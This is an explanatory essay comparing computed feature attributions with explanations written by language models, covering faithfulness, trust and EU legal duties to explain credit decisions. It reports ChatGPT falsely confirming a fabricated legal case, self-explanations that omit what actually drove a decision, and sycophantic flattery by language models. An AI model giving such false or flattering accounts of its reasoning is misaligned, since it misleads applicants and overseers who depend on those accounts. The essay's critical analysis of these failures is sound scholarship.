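# Does algorithmic provenance make an explanation meaningful?

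## Computed and generated explanations of AI models

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gave a particular output, or of how it carries out a task. People want these explanations because most modern models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose numbers are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. An engineer can read every number in such a network and still not know why it rejected one loan applicant and accepted another. The field that studies this problem is called explainable AI or interpretability.

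Explanations come about in two main ways. A *computed explanation* is the output of a fixed, published procedure applied to a model, an input and settings the analyst chooses beforehand. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same model, input and settings should get the same result, apart from some noise if the procedure draws random samples. A *generated explanation* is text that a language model writes to explain its own behaviour or another model's. The two differ in *provenance*, which is how an explanation came about, as distinct from whether it is true or useful.

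Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a model that multiplies two inputs, income and time in the current job, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The lender grants a loan when the score exceeds 0.6. Real credit models have many more inputs and more complex formulas, but a reader can check this one by hand. One applicant has 0.5 for income and 0.4 for time in the job, so the score is 0.2 and the lender refuses the loan. When the applicant asks why, the lender can send a list of scores or a paragraph of prose.

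### Computed explanations

Most computed explanations in everyday use are *feature attributions*, which give each part of the input a score meant to show how much it contributed to the output.

The oldest method still in wide use is gradient saliency. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the linear model, where the size of each input's weight shows how much that input matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear approximation fits it well near any one input, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the output with respect to each input. A computer finds all of them in a single backward pass through the network. For an image classifier this gives one number per pixel, which the analyst plots as a heat map. The maps carry some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects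 in a 2013 image-recognition contest and got an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although they had not trained their network on object locations. For the loan applicant, the derivative is 0.4 for income and 0.5 for tenure, so a tiny improvement in tenure would raise the score slightly more than the same improvement in income.

Gradients have a blind spot, though. Take a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though nothing else could have raised the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate integrated gradients. Their method needs a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the features contribute (a black image, for instance). It moves in a straight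 line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline, $i$ the feature, and $\alpha$ the position along the line. In practice, the computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted this property for cases where the model's numerical output matters, not only its top label. Their example, a model that sets insurance premiums from people's credit features, was close to the loan case.

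For the refused applicant, a natural baseline is an applicant with the highest value on both inputs, whose score is 1. The refused applicant's score differs from the baseline's by −0.8, and integrated gradients attributes −0.35 of this to income and −0.45 to tenure. The analyst chose that baseline, and a different one would have given different attributions.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which explains the predictions of any classifier without examining its internals. LIME makes many variants of an input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the classifier on each one. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants that are closer to the input and limiting the number of terms so that a person can read them.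 The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. In one demonstration, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, no short linear formula describes it, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and telling the user.

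SHAP takes its rule from game theory. The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The idea is to reveal the features to the model one at a time, note how much the output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average that movement over every possible order of arrival. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ for the model's output when it knows only the features in the subset $S$, the score is

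$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the movement. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ in a random order.

In the loan example, the calculation starts from the applicant with full marks. If income changes first, the score falls from 1 to 0.5; if it changes after tenure, the score falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Averaging the two changes, −0.5 and −0.2, gives −0.35 for income. The same calculation for tenure gives −0.45. These values match those from integrated gradients because the toy model is a product of two numbers. On most real models, the two methods give different results.

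Applying the formula raises two practical problems. The first is that most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to decide what "not knowing" a feature means. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over values the missing features might take, often assuming for simplicity that features vary independently. The second problem is that the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. According to Sarpong and Commey, exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software usually estimates the values from samples or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

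All four methods score the input, but none shows how the model gets from that input to its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on model internals. To study what happens inside the model, researchers look for a *circuit*, a part of the network's computation said to carry out a given behaviour. They find circuits by *intervention*, which means changing or removing an internal part of the model and watching what happens to the output.

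Suppose the lender replaces its two-input model with a language model that reads the whole application and writes "approve" or "refuse". In a technique called activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the real application, then on a corrupted copy with a different income figure, and stores the internal values from the second run. The researcher then reruns the real application while overwriting one internal part with its stored value. If the probability of "refuse" drops sharply, that part carries information about income that the answer depends on. If the probability doesn't change, the part probably doesn't carry such information, or another part does the same job as a backup.

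Doing this by hand for every connection takes a very long time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still picks the behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, a matching set of corrupted prompts, a measure of success, the size of the units to test and a threshold. ACDC then works backwards from the output, substituting the corrupted value at each connection and checking how much further the model's predictions shift. If the extra shift falls below the threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection, and the connections that remain at the end form the circuit.

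Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 Small, an early, small language model, to find the connections it uses to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand. That is a good result for a search procedure, although they also report that the algorithm is not robust and fails under some settings. Faster methods now use gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and newer tools draw an "attribution graph" for a single prompt.

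ACDC returns a list of connections without explaining what any of them is for. Conmy and colleagues state that a researcher must still work out what each part does and test that guess. Researchers have used language models for this work, among other tasks.

### Generated explanations

The most familiar generated explanation is the *self-explanation*, which a model gives of its own answer. For example, the lender's language model may explain a refusal by writing that the applicant has spent too little time in their current job. The model can write this reason before or after its answer, but the reason can influence the decision only if it comes first, because the model then generates the answer from text that includes the reason.

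A self-explanation can be a list of numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to judge film reviews and to give every word an importance score between −1 and 1. For the review "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75 each and "that" zero. The list looks just like a computed feature attribution, but ChatGPT wrote the numbers the way it writes any other text, without a procedure that deleted words or took gradients. A reader who saw only the list could not tell its provenance. On the team's tests, these scores did about as well as LIME and as occlusion, which deletes one word at a time and records the change. The lists themselves differed a lot from the computed ones. The study covered one task and a model that is now old, so it mainly shows that computed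 scores aren't automatically better.

Many models also produce *written reasoning*, often called a chain of thought, which consists of intermediate steps written before the answer. This has a better claim to be an explanation than a paragraph added afterwards, because each new word depends on the words before it, so the text takes part in the computation. However, *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that such text reads like a logical derivation yet can leave out factors that changed the final answer. For example, the lender's model might write sensibly about job tenure without mentioning that the applicant's postcode changed the decision.

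In a third use, one model writes labels for parts of another. Researchers can split a network's internal activity into thousands of recurring patterns, which they call features (a different sense from the input features above). These patterns have no names, so a language model reads the passages on which each is most active and writes a short description, such as "mentions of unstable employment". Barez and colleagues also describe language models that take in another model's internal activity directly and answer questions about it in plain words. Such a model may instead reconstruct the original prompt from the activity and guess a likely answer. According to the survey, recent studies found this failure to be severe and common.

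The two kinds of explanation often appear in one document. A bank may compute SHAP values and have a language model turn them into a letter, which is all the applicant sees. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, favour this use, since few applicants can do much with a table of attributions. They also warn that the language model may over-interpret the numbers, omit some of them, or invent causes.

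### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing but wrong, so researchers distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what led the model to its output, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers kept confusing the two. If the lender's model based its decision on the postcode, a fluent letter attributing the decision to job tenure would be plausible but unfaithful. An accurate list of several thousand internal connections might be faithful but unconvincing to any reader.

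Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. The judge can't catch the error by reading the explanation more carefully, because that would require knowing how the model reasoned, and a judge who already knew that would not need the explanation.

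An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed basis for an answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their performance improves, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on. A few lines of fixed code could produce these highlights without a language model, given some signal of when the answer is right.

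*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound good over accurate ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat Sarkar's argument that a model explaining itself has no special access to the process behind its answer. However, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), self-explanations helped other models predict what the explaining model would do. For the best performers, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

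Measuring faithfulness is hard for both kinds of explanation because nobody can directly compare an explanation with the model's true reasoning. Researchers rely on indirect tests instead. A common one deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and can capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models. Because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, judged for a particular model, task or region of inputs.

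### Who relies on explanations

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what someone will use it to decide. An *overseer* is anyone who must make a decision about a model based on an explanation, and these decisions vary a good deal. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) includes legal compliance, debugging and customer trust among the reasons for wanting explanations.

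Developers use explanations to find faults and to choose between models. The newsgroup classifier, for example, had 94% accuracy, which would have seemed to justify releasing it, but the explanation gave a reason not to. An auditor, inside or outside the company, has to decide whether to approve a system or investigate further. This requires judging the model as a whole, while most of the methods above explain one output at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. For the second purpose, they select a small, varied set of explained cases for a person to inspect. This helps, but the auditor is still generalising from a sample.

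A regulator may need to know whether the reasons a lender gives are the reasons its model used, and whether to order a change. The applicant has to decide whether to contest the refusal, or what to do differently before applying again. Even a correctly calculated attribution can mislead the applicant. Integrated gradients and SHAP both assign the larger share of the refusal to job tenure, −0.45 against −0.35. An applicant could easily conclude that staying longer in the job would secure the loan, but with tenure at its maximum and income unchanged, the score is 0.5, still under the lender's threshold of 0.6. The attribution correctly divides the gap from the baseline, but it doesn't show which changes would get the loan approved.

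Overseers rarely get to check an explanation of an AI model themselves. They receive the finished explanation, perhaps with a note of its source, such as a SHAP calculation, an automated circuit search, or a language model. Many people would trust the first two more than the third because of the source alone. Can an overseer judge how far to trust an explanation from knowing how it was produced?

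## The argument for trusting a fixed procedure

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that provenance matters a great deal. Sarkar calls an explanation *mechanismal* if it aims to represent some part of the process that produced a model's output. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are classic examples. When a user asks a language model to explain itself, the model writes what Sarkar calls an *exoplanation*, which looks like an explanation but comes from outside the process it describes.

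Suppose the lender's language model has written "refuse" and the applicant asks why. The model generates its reply as it does any other text, by predicting one likely word after another. According to Sarkar, a real mechanistic explanation would refer to the training data, the model's parameters or its activations (the internal values it computed on the way to "refuse"). If the model has no access to these while it writes, it is "theoretically impossible" for the reply to reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the explanation is still predicted text.

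Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing fake cases generated by ChatGPT. The lawyers tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. The response was that it was real and that they could find it in legal databases.

Herrewijnen and colleagues, who adopt this argument, say only that self-explanations are "unlikely" to reflect real introspection. They add that asking the model for an explanation can itself change its decision, so the model may explain a different decision from the one it would otherwise have made.

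The wider case for preferring computed explanations to generated ones has five premises:

1. The model, the input and the settings determine a computed explanation.
2. It therefore depends on the model, and not on what the reader would like to hear.
3. An explanation that depends on the model in this way is a true account of why the model behaved as it did.
4. A true account of why the model behaved as it did is what an overseer needs.
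5. Text that a language model generates lacks these properties.

The first premise is close to a definition. The others don't follow from it, though they can seem to. The main reason they don't is that "computed" suggests repeatability, dependence on the model, absence of motive, and openness to inspection, and an explanation can have some of these properties without the others.

### What "computed" runs together

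Repeatability is the easiest of these to get, and a language model can have it too. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. If the software always picks the most probable token, the randomness is gone. *State over Tokens* describes the whole process as one fixed function applied again and again:

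$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Here $S_k$ is the text so far, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, and $\oplus$ means appending the new token. Random token choices fit the same description if the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, counts as another input. A lender could therefore publish its model, its prompt and its rule for picking tokens, and the model's self-explanation would be the output of a fixed procedure. The first premise would then be as true of the self-explanation as of a SHAP score.

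In practice, Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, the same model and input can give different explanations on different runs. LIME also draws random samples, so an analyst has to fix the seed to get the same scores twice. Repeatability is still useful because an auditor can rerun the procedure to catch a score that someone miscopied or invented, but it doesn't protect against a procedure that gives the same wrong answer every time.

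A procedure's output can depend on the model without explaining the model's decisions. A checksum, for example, is a short string that a formula computes from a file so that engineers can detect changes to the file. Altering one weight among billions will almost certainly change the string, so a checksum depends on the model more tightly than any attribution does. If the lender added the loan application to the file, the string would depend on the input as well. An auditor can use a checksum to confirm that the lender is running the model the auditor examined, but the checksum doesn't tell a refused applicant why the loan was refused. It would still pass the randomisation tests that researchers use to detect attribution maps that don't depend on the model.

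LIME and SHAP have the opposite limitation, because their results depend only on part of what there is to know about a model. In their standard forms, both work from inputs and outputs alone. Suppose the lender from the earlier example, whose model multiplies income $a$ by job tenure $b$, replaces it with a model that computes

$$\frac{(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2}{4}$$

This equals $ab$ for every applicant. For the refused applicant, with 0.5 and 0.4, the new model squares 0.9 and 0.1, takes the difference of 0.8 and divides by four, which gives 0.2 as before. The two models use different steps, but LIME and SHAP return the same scores for both when run with the same settings. They can't represent the steps because they have no access to them. Neither method is mechanismal by the standard Sarkar applies to language models, which requires some reference to training data, parameters or activations.

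The applicant probably doesn't care which arithmetic the lender uses, so LIME and SHAP may still be useful. They show how the output responds to changes in the input. Anyone with permission to query the model could collect that information, including a second language model that tried some variant inputs and wrote up the results.

A self-explanation may be more closely connected to the model's internals than the word "exoplanation" suggests. *State over Tokens* notes that as a language model writes each new token, it either recreates its internal values for the earlier text exactly or reads them from a stored copy. If the refusal and the explanation are in the same conversation, the values that led to "refuse" are available to the computation that writes the explanation. The model may not use them, or may describe them wrongly, but their availability makes "theoretically impossible" too strong.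 Experiments have to settle how accurate self-explanations are, by comparing what a model writes with how it behaves.

Computed explanations have a real advantage in that they aren't designed to please the reader. The formula for a Shapley value has no term for the reader's wishes, whereas developers train language models to give answers that people like. Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute part of the appeal of self-explanations to sycophancy, the tendency of these models to agree with users or flatter them. Removing the randomness wouldn't help, because a model trained to give pleasing answers would still give them, only in the same words each time. The second premise therefore doesn't follow from the first.

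However, this advantage applies only to the formula, and an analyst with a motive still chooses the settings. With the earlier baseline of full marks on both inputs, SHAP attributes more of the refused applicant's shortfall to tenure than to income, so tenure looks like the main problem. The lender could instead use a successful applicant with 1 for income and 0.7 for tenure as the baseline, since that applicant's score of 0.7 is also enough for a loan. The attributions would then be −0.275 for income and −0.225 for tenure, and income would look like the main problem. Both calculations are correct, so a lender that would rather talk about income can publish the second one.

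Openness to inspection makes that trick detectable. If the lender has to publish the baseline, a critic can object to it and recalculate. The critic can object to much less in a language model's explanation, because even with published weights nobody can follow the billions of operations behind a paragraph. But a method like SHAP is also only partly open. Although anyone can read the formula, each term in it comes from running the model being explained, and those runs are still opaque.

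Sarkar speaks well of one tool that explains a language model's output through "a separate and deterministic mechanism", and of chatbots that cite web pages a user can open. In both cases, separateness seems to matter more than determinism. A user can check a cited page even if the chatbot would cite a different one tomorrow.

### Does dependence on the model make an explanation true?

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is partly right. If software has computed the refused applicant's Shapley values correctly, then changing income from the full-marks baseline to the applicant's value did move the score by −0.35, averaged over the two possible orders. A paragraph from a language model has no such guarantee, because nothing in the way it is generated ties its words to the facts they describe. But the guaranteed statement is narrow, and people who read attributions usually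 want a broader one, such as "the model refused this loan mainly because of job tenure".

*State over Tokens* has an example of how wide this gap can be. The Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can find each one from those before it by pairing them off from the two ends, multiplying each pair and adding the results:

$$42 = 1\cdot14 + 1\cdot5 + 2\cdot2 + 5\cdot1 + 14\cdot1$$

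The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to reach 42. A printout of those five numbers is exact and repeatable, and every number on it helped cause the result. But it doesn't explain how the program reached 42, because it leaves out the rule. A second program could add ten to every number it writes down and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. Its printout would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, and a reader who took those numbers at face value would misunderstand them. The paper uses this example to argue against treating a language model's written reasoning as an explanation, but the argument applies just as well to a list of internal values that a circuit search returns.

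Rudin (2018) disputes the premise in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She criticizes the *post-hoc* explanation, a second, simpler model built afterwards to imitate one that is too complex or too secret to read. She argues that such an explanation "must be wrong" somewhere, because if it matched the original on every input, the lender could discard the original and use the explanation instead. If it matches on 90% of applicants, it is wrong for one in ten, and since nobody can be certain which ones, she concludes that nobody can trust the explanations or the original model.

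Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, accused it of racial bias after fitting a linear model to its scores that included race as a factor. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate fairly well one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS has no dependence on race beyond those correlations. She would rather call such imitations "summaries of predictions" than explanations. She thinks it is better still to use a model that people can read, and for this task three rules about age and past crimes predict as accurately as COMPAS does.

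The first of these two arguments shows only that a short explanation can't be complete, not that it's false. "A higher income would have raised this applicant's score" is true of the loan model, even though it couldn't replace the model. The 90% figure also applies mainly to methods such as LIME that build a substitute model, whereas a gradient is a correct derivative however people use it. The COMPAS argument seems harder to answer. It shows that "the model has these reasons" doesn't follow from "this formula gives the same outputs", an inference that readers of LIME and SHAP scores make all the time.

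Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends LIME. He grants that a LIME model computes a different function from the original and sometimes makes different predictions, but denies that this means it gives little understanding. Scientists learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up negligible space and didn't attract each other. No real gas is like that, but a student who learns the law understands gases better than before. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations*.

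On this account, LIME's falsehoods serve similar purposes. They make the explanation simple enough to grasp. They also indicate what doesn't matter, as when LIME greys out part of an image and so represents its influence as exactly zero. And they direct attention to one causal pattern among many. His example is a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies until LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background. LIME's linear formula was nothing like the network's calculation, but the finding about snow was correct and useful.

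This is a good reply to the claim that post-hoc explanations can never help, but it gives less support to trusting any particular one. Scientists know fairly well when the gas law breaks down, whereas an applicant with a page of LIME scores doesn't know whether the linear formula holds in their case. Fleisher accepts that plain mistakes can also make a model simpler, and counts simplicity as a sign of idealisation only when the model succeeds in other ways, such as making accurate predictions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also defends idealisation as normal scientific practice and discusses how to distinguish it from deceptive explanation.

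The reply also weakens the case against generated text. If we can trust LIME because it picks out a real pattern and predicts well within known limits, we can trust a sentence for the same reasons. "This classifier looks for snow" leaves out nearly everything about the network, but an engineer can test it by editing the snow out of some pictures. The test works the same way whether the sentence came from LIME, a colleague or a chatbot.

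### Instruments, witnesses and track records

Preferring a SHAP score to a written explanation is a bit like preferring a thermometer to a friend's guess at the temperature. The thermometer's reading has a physical cause, while the friend might be careless, dishonest or eager to please. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* surveys a debate about when a listener may believe a speaker. Reductionists hold that the listener needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, while their opponents hold that the listener may believe the speaker unless there is some reason for doubt.

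Ernest Sosa, a philosopher of knowledge, thinks trusting what people say is more like trusting an instrument than it seems. We can learn what other people think only through language, which he regards as an instrument. We can rely on our own senses by default, but we need some rational basis for trusting any instrument, and we gain it mostly by using the instrument and finding it accurate. Critics object that trusting a witness involves more than judging reliability, because people take attitudes towards a speaker that would make no sense towards a device. For example, a witness who lies wrongs the listener in a way that a broken thermometer does not.

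Language models fit neither category well. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds difficulties with treating beliefs people get from chatbots as instrument readings, and also with relying on testimony alone. It proposes a classification that doesn't start from the properties of the AI. But if Sosa is even roughly right, the classification matters less, because an overseer needs evidence of reliability for both a SHAP score and a paragraph from a language model.

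In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) work out what such evidence could look like for computer simulations. A simulation takes too many steps for a person to check them all. On their view, *computational reliabilism*, a researcher can still be justified in believing a result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso makes another good one more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it was a lucky cup from a bad one. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán extends the account to algorithms in general, as an alternative to seeking justification in their inner workings.

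They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The strongest is *verification and validation*. Verification means checking that the program correctly solves its equations, and validation means checking that those equations fit the real world. An engineer can verify SHAP software by comparing its output with Shapley values calculated by hand for something like the loan formula. Validation would mean checking that Shapley values match what drove a model's decisions, which is much harder because there's usually no independent record of what drove them. A fixed, published procedure helps a great deal with verification but only a little with validation.

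A second source is robustness, or agreement between models built on different assumptions. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy that agreed closely on when infections would peak. The simulations differed by 5–10% on how many people would fall ill, and the modellers traced this to one simulation's simpler model of who meets whom. Agreement between attribution methods could similarly count as evidence, and disagreement would need an explanation of this kind. The other two sources are a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

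They add a requirement that ordinary reliabilism lacks. Someone who vouches for a simulation based on some check must also have reasons to think the check is reliable. Otherwise the trust may rest on something like a faulty random number generator that nobody has examined.

A fixed procedure makes a track record easier to build because its past results remain evidence about its next one, whereas a provider can replace a language model overnight and leave users with a record of a model they no longer have. But a track record has to cover the same kind of claim and the same kind of model as the explanation being judged. LIME's success in exposing a newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" is weak evidence about how well it explains credit decisions. Under computational reliabilism, trust also isn't limited to formulas, so a language model whose explanations had a long record of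 predicting another model's behaviour would deserve more trust than an attribution method with no record.

A good record is an average, so it can include a serious error. Face-recognition software might nearly always identify the right suspect and then pick out one innocent person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that a single error that serious can be grounds for no longer calling the software reliable. Defenders of computational reliabilism disagree, but the person wrongly identified might understandably agree with Humphreys. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* applies the theory to people with a stake in such systems, including the public. Since errors can have serious moral and legal consequences, these people can't responsibly assume that a result is correct. They have to assess whether the system deserves trust, and a list of scores and the word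 "SHAP" give an applicant very little basis for doing so.

### What the overseer wants to know

Sarkar gives little support to the fourth premise, that overseers need a true account of why the model behaved as it did. Sarkar holds that mechanismal explanations "are not the aim in and of themselves" and that the aim is to help people decide whether an output is correct, whether to trust it and how to fix it. People rarely explain their own actions by describing their neurons. Similarly, if a language model writes a spreadsheet formula, the user needs to know what the formula does, and an account of the network's activations would only get in the way.

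Sometimes the important fact is what a model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is and leaves judges to combine that with the score themselves, though many judges may not know this. Feature attributions wouldn't reveal the omission, because they score only the model's inputs.

Truth matters more when the explanation is for a refused applicant. Fleisher, who is willing to accept falsehoods in LIME, distinguishes understanding how a model works from the moral reasons that a lender owes to someone it turns away. If the lender tells an applicant that their income was too low, then income must have driven the decision. The applicant must also be able to understand the reason, so a list of activations would not be enough even if it were true.

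## What "meaningful" requires in law and in standards

The law also requires lenders to give refused applicants an explanation. In the European Union this duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions made by a computer alone that seriously affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A lender may make such a decision if a contract requires it or the applicant has consented, but Article 22 then entitles the applicant to have a human step in, to give their view and to contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation doesn't define "meaningful", which could cover anything from one sentence to the full source code.

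### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment to CK. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more.

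The company had told CK a score and said it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. This is a crude feature attribution. An Austrian federal court found in 2019 that this explanation didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The explanation may also have been untrue, because the information CK received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

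The company supplied nothing more after losing, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that CK had already received enough information. She sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should hand over at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" requires.

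The Court first compared the words used for "meaningful" in the regulation's official languages. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian version uses one for "relevant", and the Spanish version stresses importance. The English and German words can mean either that a person can understand the information or that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so an explanation has to satisfy all of them.

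The Court then reasoned that, for automated decisions, the main purpose of the right in Article 15(1)(h) is to let people use their rights under Article 22. People can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so the Court read the provision as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it.

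The person must at least be able to understand which of their data the system used. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell them how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a *counterfactual explanation*. The Court also held that if the Vienna court found that Dun & Bradstreet's "actual" assessment differed from the result it had sent to CK, the company must explain why.

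The Vienna court thought that only the expert's list would let anyone verify what the company said, and it asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to do so. The Court requires the explanation to describe what the company really did, but not to contain enough for CK to confirm it. She can check her own data under the general right of access. It is much harder to establish from a short, plain account whether the company used those data as it describes, and a formula that would help an expert establish this may mean nothing to CK.

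The Court's treatment of trade secrets partly solves this. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. An official may therefore see the formula while the applicant sees only a summary, which is reasonable if the official has the skill and time to compare the two.

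### The EU AI Act

The GDPR right is clearest for decisions that a computer makes alone. The EU's AI Act covers decisions in which a person uses a system's output. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets a person ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes for the leasing industry.

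Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A fully automated refusal would therefore mostly remain under the GDPR, and Article 86 would matter more when a loan officer turns someone down after reading a score. Article 86 doesn't mention contesting the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable consumers to contest decisions, which would bring Article 86 close to the Court's reading of the GDPR.

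It isn't entirely clear when Article 86 took effect, but on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main requirements for systems like credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. However, it postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026.

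A lender could object that Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and that the rule classifying credit scoring as high-risk has been postponed. On this view, the right exists but covers no system until December 2027. Article 111(2) leaves a further gap. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operator only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this also exempts a lender from Article 86 if it keeps an older scoring system unchanged. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended Act doesn't change the GDPR, so for now an applicant in the EU would do better to rely on the GDPR.

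The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the provider of a high-risk system must put in its technical documentation, which goes to authorities and to the bodies that assess compliance. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its parameters. The provider must also assess which technical measures would help the organisations using the system to interpret its outputs. This information describes the system as a whole, so a complete Annex IV file could still leave CK's question unanswered.

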